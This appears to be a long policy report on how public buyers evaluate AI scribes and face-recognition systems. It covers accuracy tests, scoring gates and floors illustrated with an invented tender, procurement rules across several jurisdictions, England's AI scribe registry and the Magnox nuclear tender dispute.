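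The VA also planned pilots at 10 facilities, with criteria that include user acceptance and veterans' perceptions, according to GovCIO Media's *VA to Roll Out Ambient Listening Pilots at 10 Facilities*. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Transforming care through conversation* reports that clinicians saved an average of two minutes of note-taking per appointment in early testing. These measures are useful for showing whether people like a scribe and save time with it, but a scribe that does well on both can still omit a patient's medication.

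### Face-recognition purchases

Buyers of face recognition have an advantage over buyers of AI scribes because NIST has tested commercial face recognition algorithms since 2000. Vendors submit their software and NIST runs it, so vendors cannot pick their best results. Many public and private contracts require a NIST evaluation, according to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms*.

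The Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025) allowed police to use an algorithm if it had found at least 98% of true matches on several NIST datasets and showed "minimal" differences between demographic groups. The directive does not define "minimal" or set a limit on false matches.

The missing limit matters most for searches of a large database. Virginia's list uses NIST's search results with no threshold, so the software always returns its best guess. An algorithm can score 99% this way and still return a stranger's photo whenever the person is not in the database. NIST's tests that compare one photo with another are safer for this purpose, because NIST can report missed matches at a threshold that keeps false matches to a low rate, such as 0.03%.

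India's tender for a national police system had a similar emphasis. It asked for systems that put the right person among the top two results for photos taken from the front, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric accuracy with masks added as criteria*. Biometric Update's *Agency criticized for blocking Indian firms from national biometric facial recognition system* reports that some people at an earlier meeting with bidders objected to the preference for vendors that had taken part in NIST's tests. An official replied that the requirement was meant to ensure systems could work together. This is a weak justification, since NIST's tests are mainly valuable for measuring errors.

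To replace the Cognitec algorithm, Britain's Home Office held an open competition and judged the algorithms partly on how they performed in the Home Office's own test environment. It chose one from the French company Idemia, and the National Physical Laboratory then tested the version that the Home Office planned to use. The laboratory found settings that combined high accuracy with no significant differences between groups, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test.

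This is the best design among these purchases, because the buyer controlled the first test and an independent laboratory ran the second. It still depends on police using the right settings. The Cognitec algorithm found over 99% of true matches at the setting police used, but in some circumstances it was more likely to wrongly include members of certain groups. The Home Office says it will monitor the new system in use.

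### US federal rules on testing

M-25-22 gives federal agencies a general instruction to test AI products where practicable. Agencies must also follow M-25-21, an April 2025 White House memo on using AI, which requires them to test "high-impact" systems before deployment. These include many systems that affect people's health, rights or access to public services. An agency that cannot inspect a vendor's model may instead test the model by sending it questions and checking the answers.

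Neither memo sets a minimum number of test cases or an acceptable error rate. This is understandable, because the same numbers would not suit both a chatbot and a medical device. But an agency could comply with a test as small as Ontario's and learn very little. The memos would be more useful if they required agencies to state the highest error rate their test could not rule out.

### Model updates after the award

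An accuracy score applies only to the version that the buyer tested. A scribe company may switch to a new language model a month after joining a three-year list, and the new version may transcribe accented speech better but leave out more details. Virginia required police to confirm with the vendor that their face recognition algorithm was the one that had met the accuracy standard. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* also required vendors to supply new NIST results every year. These rules ended on 1 July 2026, and campus police now need a law that expressly allows them to buy face recognition.

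The Open Contracting Partnership recommends contract terms on version control, notice of changes and rollback to an earlier version. Notice is the most important for testing, because a buyer cannot retest an update it does not know about. The contract should also define which changes require a new test, so that replacing the language model triggers one and changing the colour of a button does not.

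A buyer that retests often will sometimes fail a good product by chance. Under the rule allowing up to two serious errors in 100 recordings, a scribe with a steady error rate of 1% has a 92% chance of passing each test but only a 44% chance of passing ten in a row. Removing a product after one failure would therefore be too harsh.

The buyer could test the product on another 100 recordings and remove it only if it fails again. A scribe with a 1% error rate would fail both tests about 0.6% of the time, while one with a 10% rate would fail both more than 99% of the time. Until the second result arrives, the vendor can switch doctors back to the last version that passed.

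## Gates that stop a critical failure being offset

Even a good accuracy test is of little use if a vendor that does badly on it can make up the lost points elsewhere. Gates prevent this by excluding any bid that fails a critical requirement, however well it scores on everything else. Buyers can design gates in several ways, but some rules that look like gates still let a failing product win.

The invented tender for a single AI scribe, which vendor A won despite producing the worst notes, shows how the designs differ. Each criterion's weight is in brackets.

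| Vendor | Locality (30%) | Paperwork (35%) | Other (25%) | Accuracy (10%) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 80 | 20 | **83.5** |
| B | 20 | 80 | 80 | 95 | 63.5 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 70 | 75 | 64 |
| D | 90 | 30 | 90 | 85 | 68.5 |

The next table defines each design and gives its result for these four bids.

| Design | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Mandatory requirement** | Officials exclude any bid that fails a yes-or-no condition, here scoring at least 70 on an accuracy test | A is out, D wins |
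| **Floor on one criterion** | Officials score accuracy and exclude any bid below 70 | A is out, D wins |
| **Floors on two criteria** | The same, plus a floor of 50 for paperwork | A and D are out, C wins |
| **Elimination in stages** | Officials take the criteria one at a time and drop bids at each stage | Depends on the stages |
| **Critical criterion first** | The most accurate bid wins, and other criteria only break ties | B wins |
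| **Worst score** | Officials compare each bid's lowest score, and the highest of these wins | C wins |
| **Weighted geometric mean** | Officials raise each score to the power of its weight and multiply the results | A wins |
| **Veto threshold** | A bid cannot beat a rival that leads it by 50 or more on accuracy | A, B and D remain |
| **Acceptance test** | The top bid gets the contract only if its product then scores at least 70 on an accuracy test | A fails, D gets the contract |

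### Mandatory requirements and floors

A mandatory requirement and a floor can exclude exactly the same bids, but a bid earns points on a criterion with a floor and none for meeting a mandatory requirement.

Either gate works only if officials check the evidence. If the province accepts a bidder's signed statement that its scribe would score at least 70, bidder A can sign one and win with its original total.

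With floors for both accuracy and paperwork, C beats B by 64 to 63.5, although B's notes are much more accurate. The floors exclude bids that the province considers unacceptable, but it still ranks the rest by a score that gives locality three times the weight of accuracy.

Floors cannot correct bad weights on an approved-supplier list either. If the pass mark is 70, only vendor A qualifies under the original weights, so an accuracy floor would exclude A and leave the list empty.

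Under the alternative weights, which give accuracy 40%, B and D are the only two of the four vendors to qualify, with or without an accuracy floor of 70. But without the floor, a vendor with 55 for accuracy and full marks on everything else would also qualify.

### Elimination in stages

When each stage has a fixed minimum, the order of the stages does not affect which bids pass. Bids B and C pass whether the province checks accuracy or paperwork first.

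The order does affect the amount of work. Checking 100 notes at ten minutes each takes about 17 hours per vendor. If the province looks at paperwork first, it doesn't have to check D's notes.

A stage can also keep a fixed number of bids, such as the two most accurate. B and D would then go through, and D would win on the weighted total. C would drop out even though its accuracy of 75 is above the floor. This kind of stage is not a gate, because two scribes would go through even if every scribe in the tender were dangerous.

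The buyer should also announce whether scores from earlier stages count in the final one. C leads B by half a point if all four scores count. If only locality and other qualities count, C's lead grows to 9.5 points, because B gets no credit for its better notes and paperwork.

### Ranking by accuracy or by the worst score

Putting accuracy first prevents a small advantage in locality from outweighing a large difference in note quality. But a scribe with 96 for accuracy and zero for everything else would beat B, even though its accuracy score is only one point higher and the gap might be due to luck. The province could reduce this problem by treating all accuracy scores from 90 to 100 as equal and using the other criteria to choose among the scribes in that range.

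Ranking bids by their lowest score favours balanced ones. The earlier bid that scored 45 for both accuracy and security could not win under any weights, but it wins under this rule because each rival's lowest score is zero.

The drawback is that the rule makes every criterion equally critical. B loses to C because B's lowest score is 20 for locality, which doesn't affect patients. If the province compares only the worse of each bid's accuracy and paperwork scores, B wins with 80. The scales also have to match, so that a 20 for paperwork is about as bad as a 20 for accuracy.

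Neither of these rules excludes anyone, so a buyer has to add a cutoff before using them for an approved-supplier list. Requiring a supplier's lowest score to be at least 50 is the same as setting a floor of 50 on every criterion.

### The geometric mean

With scores between 0 and 1, the weighted geometric mean is

G = s₁^(w₁) × s₂^(w₂) × … × sₙ^(wₙ).

Since the formula multiplies the scores, a zero on any criterion makes the total zero. This seems to solve the problem of compensation, but A still wins comfortably:

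1^0.30 × 0.9^0.35 × 0.8^0.25 × 0.2^0.10 ≈ 0.78.

C comes second with 0.64, followed by D with 0.61 and B with 0.54. B comes last because of its low score for locality, which has three times the weight of accuracy.

Under the formula, a low score on a criterion with a small weight barely lowers a bid's total. The table shows how far the total falls below what the bid would get with full marks on that criterion.

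| Score on the criterion | Loss at 4% weight | Loss at 10% weight | Loss at 40% weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 7% | 24% |
| 10% | 9% | 21% | 60% |
| 1% | 17% | 37% | 84% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With Ontario's 4% weight for accuracy, a scribe that earned a tenth of the accuracy marks would lose only about 9% of its total. In the invented tender, A would still beat C if its accuracy score fell from 20 to 3. Only a score of exactly zero would rule a scribe out, and evaluators will rarely give a zero to one that gets some things right.

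A geometric mean is a poor substitute for a floor, but it may still be useful for ranking the bids that pass one, because it favours balanced bids more than a weighted sum does.

### Veto thresholds

Vetoes come from ELECTRE, a family of decision methods that the French mathematician Bernard Roy began developing in the 1960s. ELECTRE compares bids in pairs. One bid outranks another if it meets two conditions:

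- The criteria on which it is at least as good carry enough of the weight, for example 60%.
- It does not trail by the veto threshold or more on any criterion that has one.

A is at least as good as B and C on criteria carrying 90% of the weight, and at least as good as D on criteria carrying 65%. Without a veto, A would outrank all three. With a veto threshold of 50 on accuracy, it outranks none of them, because its accuracy score is 75 below B's, 55 below C's and 65 below D's.

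But none of the other bids outranks A either, because each matches or beats it only on criteria that carry at most 35% of the weight. Only C drops out, because B and D both outrank it. The province still has to choose between A, B and D, so the veto has stopped A from winning outright but has not eliminated it.

A veto based on comparing rival bids also has no effect when all the products are equally bad. A later version of the method, ELECTRE TRI, avoids this by comparing each bid with a fixed standard. If the standard for accuracy is 70 and the veto threshold is 20, a scribe that scores 50 or less cannot qualify. A score between 50 and 70 counts against the scribe, but good scores on other criteria can make up for it.

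This is more lenient than a floor of 70 and makes sense when quality declines gradually before becoming unacceptable, but it is harder to explain to a losing bidder. A buyer could get nearly the same effect with a floor of 50 and a reasonable weight for accuracy.

### Acceptance tests

When an award depends on an acceptance test, the buyer chooses the highest-scoring bid and tests the product before using it. If the product fails, the buyer moves to the next bid, as Bahrain planned to do with its labour-market portal.

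The main advantage is that the buyer can spend more on each test. The province would test A and then D, so at 100 recordings each it would check 200 notes instead of 400. It could also run the test in its own clinics, with their microphones and background noise. The saving is smaller for an approved-supplier list, because every product on the list has to pass.

The tender documents should set out the test, the passing score and what happens if the winner fails. Otherwise, the province may end up arguing with A about whether 20 is good enough after telling D that it lost.

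### Rewarding accuracy above the floor

Since vendors have no reason to exceed a floor on its own, buyers can also award points for accuracy above it.

In the earlier model, a vendor chooses an accuracy of *b*/(2*k*), where *b* is its reward for full accuracy and *k* is what full accuracy would cost it. If the buyer adds an accuracy floor *f*, a vendor that bids chooses the higher of *f* and *b*/(2*k*).

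Suppose *b* is £120,000 and the accuracy floor is 0.7. The floor raises the accuracy offered by a vendor with *k* = £100,000 from 0.6 to 0.7. A vendor with *k* = £75,000 chooses 0.8 because the points make the extra accuracy worthwhile. If the buyer kept the floor but dropped the points, both would offer 0.7.

The buyer also has to decide at what score the points start. In the invented tender, a scribe at the floor of 70 gets 7 of the 10 accuracy points, so the scribes that pass can differ by no more than 3 points on accuracy. The province could instead give no points at 70 and all 10 at 100. B would then earn 8.3 points for accuracy and C 1.7. With both floors applied, the contract would go to B, the much more accurate scribe, by 62.3 to 58.2, without any change to the published weights.

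American military buyers sometimes put a dollar value on better performance, a method called "value adjusted total evaluated price". They set a minimum level of performance and reduce a bid's price, for comparison only, if its product exceeds that level. For example, a buyer might require an accuracy score of 70 and credit $1,000 for each point above that. A $115,000 bid with a score of 90 would then count as $95,000 and beat a $100,000 bid with a score of 70.

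The U.S. Army's *Army Source Selection Supplement* (2024) recommends this method mainly for products still in development, when the government can put a value on better performance and state it in the request for proposals. The method should suit an AI scribe if the buyer can estimate what an error costs.

### Choosing which criteria need a gate

Supply Ontario has agreed to set floors in future AI tenders, so it will have to decide which criteria get them. A criterion should have a floor if a failure would do serious harm, later checks would probably not catch the failure in time, and the buyer can measure the criterion before awarding the contract. The table applies this test to an AI scribe.

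| Quality | Harm if it fails | Chance of catching the failure later | Can the buyer measure it first? | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct drugs and doses | Serious | Fair, if the doctor reads the note | Yes, with hidden recordings | Floor, plus points above it |
| No important omissions | Often serious | Low, because there is nothing on the page to correct | Yes, with hidden recordings | Floor, plus points above it |
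| Similar accuracy for different accents | Serious for some patients | Low, since each doctor sees only a few cases | Yes, with enough speakers | Floor for the worst-served group |
| Security of recordings | Serious | Too late once data has leaked | Partly, through audits and attempted break-ins | Mandatory requirement before real use |
| Note templates | Small | High | Yes | Points |
| Local headquarters | None for patients | – | Yes | No gate |

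A buyer should not relax its limit on serious omissions just because doctors will review the notes.

A minimum score can exclude the wrong vendors if the buyer has not measured the quality being scored. In Ontario, a minimum score for bias controls would have excluded vendors that described their controls poorly, whether or not their AI scribes worked equally well for different patients.

How quickly a vendor can fix the failure also matters. D scores 85 for accuracy but only 30 for paperwork. If it lacks an outside security audit, the province could award it the contract on condition that it passes one before handling patient data. This seems better than rejecting D under a paperwork floor and choosing C, whose notes are worse. But if D's paperwork shows that it has leaked recordings, the province should exclude it immediately.

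Each additional gate makes it more likely that a good product will be excluded by chance. A good scribe with a 92% chance of passing each test would fail at least one of five independent tests 34% of the time. A buyer should probably use only a few gates, with larger tests for each.

The floor should be based on the harm the buyer will tolerate, such as two serious errors in 100 consultations, rather than on a round number of points. A 70% floor on Ontario's accuracy criterion would have required 14 of the 20 points. Approved vendors averaged 12, so a vendor with an average score would have failed. This may well have been the right result given the errors in the notes, but the points alone do not show whether a score of 14 would have been safe.

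### Floors under EU law

EU law allows buyers to exclude a bid for low quality before considering its price. The leading case began in 2016, when Musikene, a public foundation in Spain's Basque Country, invited bids for furniture, musical instruments and audio equipment worth about €1.16 million. Musikene made technical quality and price worth 50 points each, and excluded any bid with fewer than 35 technical points before looking at its price.

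Musikene gave a bid 5 points for each 1% off the maximum price, up to 50 points for a 10% discount. Without the floor, a bid with 20 technical points and a 10% discount would have scored 70, beating a bid with 45 technical points and a 4% discount, which would have scored 65.

The company Montte complained that the minimum technical score made technical quality worth 100% in practice and could stop the buyer, Musikene, from finding the best offer. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in its *Sentencia del Tribunal de Justicia (Sala Cuarta)* (2018) that the EU's 2014 directive permits such minimums. It reasoned that a bid below the minimum does not, in principle, meet the buyer's needs, so the buyer does not have to consider its price.

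The buyer must still consider the price of every bid that reaches the minimum, and must respect equal treatment, transparency and proportionality. The court also distinguished Musikene's fixed minimum, which every bidder could in theory have met, from procedures such as negotiation, in which buyers may drop acceptable bids to keep the number manageable.

If the floor excludes all but one bid, the court said, the buyer may reject the remaining bid and start again with different criteria. Heppinstall (2018), a British barrister, points out in *Court of Justice confirms open public procurement procedures can use a multi-stage* that the ruling applies even when a floor drastically reduces the number of bidders. The ruling is useful for AI buyers, who may find that only one product, or none, is accurate enough.

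Montte's complaint about the 100% weight is weak for another reason. Bids that pass the floor can differ by at most 15 technical points but by up to 50 price points, so the floor can make price more decisive than the equal weights suggest. A buyer that wants quality to count above the floor could start the technical points at 35, as in the example where accuracy points start at 70.

Musikene's floor also applied only to the total technical score, so a bid could pass it with a zero on a part worth up to 15 points. Some EU tenders set a floor for every criterion. The EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court (Fourth Chamber)* describes a 2012 tender by EU institutions with six weighted criteria and a minimum of 50% on each. The European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework also sets a minimum level for each of its eight objectives.

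### World Bank, Indian and South African rules

Since 2025, the World Bank has required rated criteria for most large international contracts it finances, according to its *Rated Criteria*. Its briefing for buyers, *How to Implement Rated Criteria*, separates these criteria from minimum technical requirements, which a bid must meet first.

Buyers can also set a minimum score on the rated criteria themselves. Kumar, in *Application of Rated Criteria in WB Projects and Local Labor Participation*, explains that this minimum may apply to the total score, to a group of criteria or to a single criterion. These options can have very different effects. In the invented tender:

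- A minimum of 65 on the total removes B and C and keeps A.
- A minimum of 60% on accuracy and paperwork combined removes D, which has 42%, and keeps A, which has 74%.
- A minimum of 70 on accuracy removes only A.

Only the minimum on accuracy itself protects patients from A's notes. The other two would exclude better scribes.

Indian public buyers commonly use "qualifying marks" when they hire consultants. Firms submit their technical and price offers separately, and officials open a firm's price offer only if its technical score reaches a stated minimum. This prevents a low price from influencing the technical evaluation, but the minimum usually applies to the total technical score, so strengths can still offset weaknesses.

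South Africa calls the technical part of a bid "functionality". Its *Preferential Procurement Regulations, 2017*, since repealed, required buyers who scored functionality to publish the criteria, the points for each and the minimum qualifying score. They had to set this minimum separately for each tender.

South African draft rules published in April 2026 are more rigid. Buyers would score capability, functionality, preference (mainly support for disadvantaged groups) and price, according to Werksmans' *The shift in the evaluation criteria in South African public procurement* (2026). A bid would need at least 70% on each of the first three before officials considered its price. In June 2026 the law behind these rules was not yet in force, and the Constitutional Court was considering a challenge to how Parliament had passed it.

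A uniform 70% floor is simple and hard for officials to manipulate, but it would not reliably stop a critical failure. If accuracy made up 30% or less of the functionality points, a scribe could score zero for accuracy and still reach the floor. The floor on preference could also exclude good products. In the invented tender, a floor of 70 on locality would remove B and C and leave A as the winner. The government may have good reasons to insist on preference, but doing so may mean buying a worse product. Werksmans also warns that the rules could slow tenders down, particularly for small bidders without compliance staff.

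### Factor ratings in the United States

US agencies often rate bids in words instead of points. The Department of Defense's *PGI 215.3* refers buyers to procedures issued in August 2022, which do not allow numerical weights. Buyers state which factors are more important, and evaluators give technical factors ratings from "outstanding" to "unacceptable". A proposal with an unacceptable technical rating cannot win the contract, however good or cheap it is otherwise.

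If the department required accurate notes when buying an AI scribe, bid A's accuracy score of 20 could disqualify it. An official would then compare the strengths and weaknesses of the remaining bids and explain why the best one was worth its price.

*Numerical Scoring in Source Selection* (Edwards and Nash, 2022) traces the move away from numerical scores to a series of disputes in the 1970s and 1980s. The GAO, which also rules on complaints from losing bidders, has never objected to scores in principle, but it treats them as guides and expects officials to explain what a difference in scores means.

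A 2022 case shows what can go wrong. The Air Force scored proposals to support its cyber operations, giving each one 5, 4, 3 or 0 on each of six criteria. CETA had a weighted total of 443.33 and a price of about $140 million, while R&K had a total of 382.5 and a price of about $112 million. The evaluators argued that CETA offered 14.7% more technical value for 22.1% more money, and the Air Force chose CETA.

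In *R&K Enterprise Solutions, Inc* (2022), the GAO upheld R&K's complaint, objecting that the Air Force had relied on the scores without properly comparing what the two companies offered. The GAO had upheld a similar complaint in an earlier case after finding that officials had made an award entirely by comparing technical scores and overhead rates.

Edwards and Nash also object on mathematical grounds that the Air Force's numbers were labels for categories, and could just as well have been "excellent", "good", "fair" and "poor". Two proposals could both deserve a 4 even though one was better, so a 14.7% difference in totals did not correspond to any particular difference in value.

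The same objection applies to many weighted sums, but much less to floors, because evaluators applying a floor only have to decide whether a bid is good enough. They do not have to know whether the step from 3 to 4 is worth as much as the step from 4 to 5.

The American approach handles gates well but is less convincing on how to choose among the bids that pass. Dawes's evidence suggests that people are bad at combining several qualities in their heads, and writing an explanation may not improve their judgement. Losing bidders could more easily check a published formula that adds up the scores and sets minimum scores for a few criteria.

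An overhaul of federal purchasing rules has added an option similar to putting the critical criterion first. *Decoding a Revolution* (Panichelli, 2026) describes it as choosing the "highest technically rated with a fair and reasonable price". An agency can use this option when it decides in advance that it would not trade quality for a lower price.

B wins the invented tender if the technical rating covers only accuracy, but A wins again if the agency calculates the rating as a weighted sum of all four criteria.

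## When gates hold and when they give way

Gates are easier to write than to enforce, because enforcing one can mean turning away a supplier officials want to keep. England's registry of AI scribes uses only gates, admitting suppliers that meet a list of conditions and assigning no points or weights. A British tender for nuclear clean-up shows what can go wrong when evaluators realise their gates would exclude a strong bidder.

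### England's registry of AI scribes

In October 2025, NHS England, which oversees the country's health service, invited suppliers to apply to join its registry of ambient voice technology, the health service's term for AI scribes and similar products. The first list, in January 2026, had 19 suppliers, according to HTN's *NHS England lists 19 suppliers meeting criteria for ambient voice registry*. By 8 October 2026, NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* listed 30, including 18 of the original 19.

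The conditions come from the notice to suppliers, NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*. A supplier had to:

- register its scribe as a Class I medical device
- hold a current assessment under the health service's criteria for digital technology
- supply evidence, such as a case study, that the scribe had brought benefits in the NHS
- show that it had experience with scribes, could connect its product to NHS systems and could serve organisations of different sizes
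- send a video of what the product can do, a price list and an account of how it monitors performance.

On paper, this solves the problem with Ontario's scoring, because a supplier without the digital technology assessment cannot make up for that gap by having a local head office.

NHS England carries out only "preliminary completion checks" on what suppliers send. It does not endorse any suppliers and leaves all assurance to the local NHS organisations that buy the scribes. Those organisations can ask to see the evidence, which saves them from collecting it from 30 companies. But a practice manager could easily mistake the registry for a list of tested products, especially since NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* describes it as "an accepted list of suppliers".

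The device condition was also weaker than it sounds, because the maker of a Class I device declares its own compliance. British law requires an outside body to certify only devices in Class IIa or above, according to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). The Auditor General of Ontario held up the English rule as a model, describing registered scribes as "assessed for safety and compliance".

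*MHRA Ambient Voice Technology Guidance 2026* (York, 2026) says that NHS England introduced the rule in April 2025 without warning or a transition period. Suppliers rushed to write technical files and set up quality systems, and some NHS leaders doubted the quality of the results. York works for a consultancy that helps companies register devices. The rule probably brought it customers, so his criticism is fairly credible.

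### Scribes that are no longer medical devices

On 29 July 2026, eleven weeks after the Ontario audit came out, the MHRA announced that some scribes are not medical devices. The classification depends on the product's intended purpose, as the manufacturer describes it in instructions, labels and advertising. A scribe is a medical device if it suggests diagnoses, or if it orders tests without a clinician's approval, but not if it only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review.

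Two of the MHRA's examples are scribes that summarise conversations and work identically. The second is a medical device because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". A disclaimer elsewhere does not help a manufacturer whose sales material implies a medical use.

NHS England changed its guidance the same day and now tells buyers to check for device registration "as applicable". The rules for joining the registry became less clear. A version of the supplier notice dated 29 July still required all suppliers to have Class I accreditation. York reports that the registry has relaxed this condition, but the law firm Bird & Bird told its clients that suppliers would generally still need to register.

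In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), the industry body techUK welcomes the MHRA's clarity. BMJ's *AI scribes*, however, reports dismay among doctors that clinicians must judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objects that similar products may face different rules because of how companies market them. It also argues that summarising a consultation involves deciding what is important enough to include, which can influence a doctor's later decisions.

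The college is right about summaries. Omissions are the most common error in scribes' notes, and a note that leaves out a patient's suicidal thoughts is equally dangerous however the product is marketed. But Class I registration never involved an independent test for omissions, so England has not lost such a test.

The greater loss may come after a sale, because the duties on medical device makers to track problems with their products and report serious incidents to the MHRA don't apply to a scribe that is not a device. Its supplier must still meet the health service's clinical safety standard, which requires a written safety case, and NHS organisations have their own incident reporting systems.

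### What each system checked about accuracy

| | Ontario's approved-supplier list | England's registry |
|---|---|---|
| **Central check of notes** | Evaluators read each scribe's notes on two recordings | None in the published conditions |
| **Vendor's evidence** | Signed statement that the scribe writes comprehensive notes | Safety case, evidence of benefit, video and monitoring plan |
| **Minimum accuracy** | None | None in the published conditions |
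| **Local checks before use** | Each clinic decides, with advice from OntarioMD | Each organisation prepares a safety case, hazard log and monitoring plan |
| **Review of each note** | OntarioMD tells doctors to check | NHS England tells organisations to ensure that users review and approve |

Ontario's central check of accuracy was poor, but England's registry does not appear to include any such check. NHS England asks much more of the organisations that use scribes. It tells them to ask suppliers for error and omission rates, audit notes regularly, confirm that the product works with different accents and collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

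This is good advice, but it is an inefficient way to find out which scribes are accurate. Testing all 30 suppliers' products on 100 recordings each would take one clinician about 13 weeks at ten minutes a note. If 100 NHS organisations each tested three scribes this way, they would do ten times as much work in total and test many of the same products repeatedly. A small practice might reasonably skip the test and trust the registry.

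The benefits of scribes look substantial. NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* cites a study, sponsored by NHS England, in which clinicians using scribes spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients and appointments became 8.2% shorter. Emergency departments saw 13.4% more patients per shift. These figures are a good reason to want scribes in hospitals, but they do not show whether the registry keeps out bad ones. To find out, researchers would have to compare the errors of scribes the registry admits with those of scribes it turns away.

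### A nuclear tender that the wrong bidder won

In 2012 Britain's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA) opened a competition to run the clean-up of 12 old nuclear sites for up to 14 years. It set a funding limit of about £4.2 billion for the first seven years. Four bidders took part, and the Cavendish Fluor Partnership won in 2014 with a score of 86.48%, ahead of Reactor Site Solutions (RSS) on 85.42%. EnergySolutions, one of the companies behind RSS, sued the NDA.

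The NDA treated some of its requirements as thresholds, and its rules stated that a bid below a threshold "will be excluded from the competition". In *Energysolutions EU Ltd v Nuclear Decommissioning Authority* (2016), the High Court judge Fraser found that CFP should have failed two of them. One was a high-priority requirement on managing the supply chain, and the other concerned a large graphic summarising the planned work.

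The evaluators had been taught the rule "if in doubt, score up". While marking the bids, they realised the thresholds could exclude CFP and asked the team running the competition for guidance. One evaluator testified that some requirements had become far more important than their drafters perhaps intended, and that everyone would have found an exclusion "very regrettable". The judge concluded that the NDA had been "fudging", by which he meant choosing an outcome and then finding a score that produced it.

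The NDA had reason to be lenient, because it had spent a long time in talks with each bidder and wanted four usable offers. It argued that rejecting a good bid over a minor flaw would be disproportionate. Fraser replied that the NDA had itself described these requirements as critically important and could not decide otherwise after reading the bids.

Even if the NDA had been free to waive a failure, it should have given the low score and then waived the exclusion openly. Raising the score hid the decision from the losing bidders. Where the requirement also earned points, the higher score increased CFP's total.

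After the parties recalculated the scores, RSS had 91.48% and CFP had 85.56%, so RSS would have won by almost six points even if the NDA had openly waived both thresholds. Most of the change came from RSS's marks, which had been much too low. For example, the evaluators gave RSS the lowest score for a plan that included fencing on one site, but did not object to fences in CFP's bid.

The NDA paid £97.3 million to settle with EnergySolutions and its partner Bechtel. With advisers and staff time, the total cost to taxpayers was at least £122 million, according to the National Audit Office's *The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's Magnox contract*. The NDA also decided to end CFP's contract nine years early, as the National Audit Office's *Terminating the Magnox contract* reports. The thresholds were not to blame for the whole bill, since some of it was the ordinary cost of running the competition,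 and RSS could have sued over its low marks even if there had been no thresholds.

An independent inquiry found that the NDA had used too many pass-or-fail criteria and a scoring system so complex that mistakes were almost inevitable, according to *Buyers and bidders beware* by Freshfields, the law firm that represented EnergySolutions. The evaluators made more than 2,100 separate judgements across the four bids, so even if they had been right 99% of the time, they would have made about 21 mistakes. The NDA's board had relied on assurance reviews and legal advice that missed the problems the court later found, according to World Nuclear News' *UK audit office reports on Magnox contract*.

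The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (2021) has since limited pass-or-fail questions to selection criteria, which usually concern whether a company is fit to bid. Buyers of AI should not copy this, because it would prevent them from setting a minimum accuracy for the product. They would do better to set a few gates that they are prepared to enforce even against a bidder they like.

### Six ways that gates fail

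| Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Officials accept an attestation** | Ontario's vendors signed that their scribes wrote comprehensive notes | Test the product before approving it |
| **Officials accept a promise to comply later** | Ontario's vendors could send a timeline instead of security documents | Approval that expires unless the documents arrive |
| **Evaluators mark up a bid near the line** | The NDA kept CFP in the competition | Independent scoring and recorded reasons |
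| **The test is noisy** | Ontario used two recordings | More recordings, and a rule for repeat tests |
| **The standard is out of date** | England's supplier notice required device registration of every scribe after the MHRA had narrowed the rule | A review date for every standard |
| **Only one bidder can pass** | Floors of 70 for accuracy and paperwork would leave only B in the invented tender | A trial run on past or invented bids |

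Lenient marking is hard to prevent when evaluators can see what depends on each score. A buyer of AI scribes can have a group of clinicians mark whether each note contains a serious error, without telling them which scribe wrote it. An official who has not read the notes then counts the errors and applies the limit. If a third serious error means exclusion, the clinician who finds it cannot tell that it is the third.

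Recorded reasons help only if they refer to what is in the bid. For one disputed requirement in the nuclear tender, the evaluators did little more than repeat the scoring criteria. For another, the NDA did not call its lead evaluator as a witness, and Fraser counted this against the NDA. A reason such as "the doctor prescribed 5 mg and the note has 50 mg" is much easier to defend, because anyone with the recording can check it.

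Officials sometimes have good grounds for excusing a bidder's failure to meet a requirement. Fraser first asks whether the failure is one of form or of content. An authority may waive only trivial failures of form, and only in exceptional cases and if it treats all bidders equally and openly. English courts apply this strictly. In 2009 a judge upheld Devon County Council's rejection of a bid whose case studies arrived 26 minutes late.

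Asking a bidder to clear up an obvious mistake is safer. In 2002 an EU court ruled against the European Commission for rejecting a bid for navigation equipment over an error in its period of validity instead of asking the company what it meant. A buyer of AI could ask for a missing page of a test report, but should not let a vendor replace its notes with better ones.

Vendors' promises need a deadline that takes effect automatically. NHS England limits pilots of AI scribes to four months and forbids organisations to use pilots to avoid compliance. If Ontario had set a similar limit, a vendor that promised a security report within six months and didn't deliver it would have dropped off the list in the seventh. Without such a deadline, officials have to decide to remove a product that doctors already rely on, which they tend to find hard. US reviewers approved Microsoft's cloud service despite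 their doubts, partly because agencies were already using it.

Expiry dates should cover the product as well as the standard. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter from NHS England and the MHRA, advises hospitals to secure contract rights to deal with performance problems and new risks, including when the AI model changes. The standards may also change again soon. A national commission on regulating AI in healthcare made its recommendations in September 2026, and the government responded in October, according to the NHS's *Latest news* page.

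Gates may leave only one bidder because the others are unsafe, which is not a failure. It is a failure when the gates have little to do with safety or when there are too many of them. Suppose a tender has 50 pass-or-fail requirements and each of four good bidders has a 99% chance of meeting any one of them. If the results are independent, each bidder has a 40% chance of failing at least one requirement, and there is a 17% chance that at most one bidder will be left.

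In the nuclear case, the judge, Mr Justice Fraser, raised the possibility that all four bids would fail. The NDA thought this would have been a commercial disaster. Fraser was less worried, because rerunning a £4 billion competition could cost less than awarding the contract unlawfully. The NDA now uses scenarios to test its scoring before complex tenders, which costs less than rerunning a competition or making an unlawful award.

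### Delay and unapproved tools

The main objection to strict gates is that they delay useful products. If the 8.2% reduction in appointment length applied to a doctor with 20 fifteen-minute appointments a day, a scribe would save about 25 minutes a day. Over a three-month delay, the doctor would lose about 25 hours.

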